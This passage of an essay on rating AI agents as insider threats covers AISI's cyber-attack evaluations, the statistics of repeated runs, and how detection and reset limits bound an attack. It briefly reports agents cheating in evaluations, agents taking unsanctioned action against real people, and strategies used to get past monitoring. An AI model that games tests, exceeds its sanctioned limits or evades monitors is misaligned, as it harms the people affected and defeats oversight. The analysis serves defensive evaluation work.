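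The result is a judgement rather than a number, and it applies to one month. Part 74 requires an independent assessment of a plant's accounting system at least every 12 months. The IAEA wants operators to repeat their evaluation periodically, particularly when the threat or the facility's operation changes. For AI companies, such changes matter more than a fixed schedule. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a newer version of one model did much better than the version AISI had tested about a month earlier, although there had been no new release.

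### What a limited test of an agent certifies

That model was Claude Mythos Preview, and the test was a simulated attack on a corporate network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the April 2026 test, a 32-step attack that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The model could use up to 100 million tokens in each run. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 runs, and it completed 22 steps on average.

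If each run has a 30% chance of success and the runs are independent, ten more would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%.

If an agent succeeds in 30% of runs, and the runs are independent, it has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. A company that read "3 in 10" as "usually fails" would therefore badly underestimate an agent that can try ten times. But the 97% is very uncertain because ten runs are a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65%, and at 7%, the agent would have only about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten more runs.

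#### Whether the runs are independent

We can fairly assume that ten fresh runs of the same model on the same simulated network are independent. That assumption becomes doubtful when someone applies the 97% to a real company, because runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

Other tests show how closely repeated runs can agree. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, gave agents eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. In one setting, an Opus model fully succeeded on all eight attempts at 6 of the tasks and on no attempt at 8 others. That split would be almost impossible if every attempt at every task had the same chance of success. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each task. On one type of task, 11 of 13 agents had no task where they got every decision right on all three attempts, and the benchmark's analysis found that failures there recurred. On another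 type, GPT-6 Astra got each task entirely right on either all three attempts or none.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate variation between runs of the same task from variation between tasks. Repeated runs show how reliably an agent does a given task, but more runs "cannot correct an unrepresentative task mix". A thousand runs on AISI's network would give a very precise success rate for that network, but would not show how often the agent succeeds on others.

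Starting each run afresh doesn't guarantee that the runs are independent either. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) used new contexts and a shuffled order for its 576 runs, but cautions that these steps don't establish that the model provider's samples were independent.

*UpSkill* (2026) has a rough correction for correlated attempts. If any two of k attempts have correlation ρ, they are worth about

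k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, ten runs are worth 2.7, and the 97% falls to about 62%. Even an unlimited number of runs would be worth only 3.3. The correction is crude, and the 0.3 is only an illustration, since AISI gives no correlation for its runs.

Attempts on a real network also affect one another. A failed attempt may alert the defenders, who can then stop the rest. AISI's network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested AI systems on several simulated networks, found that they left warning signs when they faced defences. But notes from earlier agents can make later attempts more likely to succeed.

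#### Newer results and larger budgets

The April figure is already out of date. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the same attack in 2 of 10 runs. In May AISI reported 3 of 10 runs for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for the newer version of Mythos Preview. That version also completed a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 runs, which no model had done before. By August, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), autonomous attacks on weakly defended company networks were no longer limited to a few closed models.

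A failed attack is weak evidence of protection. Mythos Preview couldn't complete that second attack in April, but a newer version could a few weeks later. Even ten failures in ten runs are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 26%. At that rate, ten more runs would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

A failure may also mean that the agent ran out of budget. The token limit in these tests works much like net working time in a safe test, because it fixes how much work the attacker may do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that a score is a lower bound if success is still rising with budget when the test ends. No model that AISI tested completed the 32-step attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who split 100 million tokens into ten runs of 10 million would probably have seen ten failures and might have called the network safe. An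 agent that works unobserved for months has no such limit unless the company sets one.

Completed runs also need careful interpretation. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. It later disclosed that agents in a routine evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Agents therefore do not always stay within the limits that testers write down.

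The 3 in 10 result was narrow but useful. It showed that this version of the model, doing this much work with no defenders present, could sometimes take over a network of this kind. AISI drew a similarly limited conclusion, saying it couldn't tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

### The contents of an insider rating

A rating for the customer database could be conditional in the same way. It would have to state at least five things about the agent and the company that runs it.

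| Item | Sample entry | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions held | Source code repository and cloud account, with no way to grant itself the database | A review of the agent's credentials and what they can be used to obtain |
| Number of instances | At most 5 at a time | A limit the company sets |
| Undetected working time allowed | 6 hours on the database, summed over all instances | Half of the estimated 12 hours needed to break in |
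| Detection probability | 95% within those 6 hours | Trial attacks |
| Reset interval | One day | A schedule the company sets |

The entries depend on one another. If all five instances worked without pausing and divided the work perfectly, they would use up the 6 hours in 72 minutes and break in after another 72. The company's reaction time, R, therefore has to be under 72 minutes. In general, the time left to respond is

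(P − undetected working time allowed) / number of instances.

The daily reset protects against attacks that are too slow to attract attention. If the reset erases all of an attack's progress, an attack that does less than 12 hours of work a day across all instances never finishes. The company has to detect faster attacks before they finish. The random log checks described earlier average one detection per 20 hours of harmful work, so the chance of detecting an attack within 6 hours of harmful work is only 26%. To raise that to 95%, the company would have to check about ten times as much.

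The rating should also include a date and the model's name, because AISI's results changed substantially with a newer version of Mythos Preview. It should expire when the company changes the model, the permissions or the monitoring.

#### Whether anybody could fill it in

Nobody can yet measure several of these entries. The 12 hours for the database is only an estimate. A company can list the credentials it gave an agent but may not know what else the agent could obtain with them, as OpenAI found with its package server.

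Detection probability is the hardest to measure. A company could run trial attacks, and if it detected 59 out of 59, it could claim a detection probability of at least 95% with 95% confidence. If it missed one, it would need 93 trials to make the same claim. But the claim would cover only attacks like the ones in the trials. If Anthropic's trials had left out the 16 strategies that David Rein used to get past its monitoring, it could have detected every trial attack.

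People may also quote the 95% and forget the conditions, as buyers may do with the "30" in TL-30. The best protection is probably to mark each entry as measured, estimated or assumed. On current evidence, a company could mark very few as measured. However, two of the five, the number of instances and the reset interval, are settings the company chooses, so they need enforcement more than measurement.

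A conditional rating is still useful when some of its entries are guesses, because it shows what the protection depends on. For example, if the company raises the limit from 5 instances to 20, the time left to respond falls from 72 minutes to 18. Both figures may be wrong if the 12-hour estimate is wrong, but the company still has only a quarter as long to respond.
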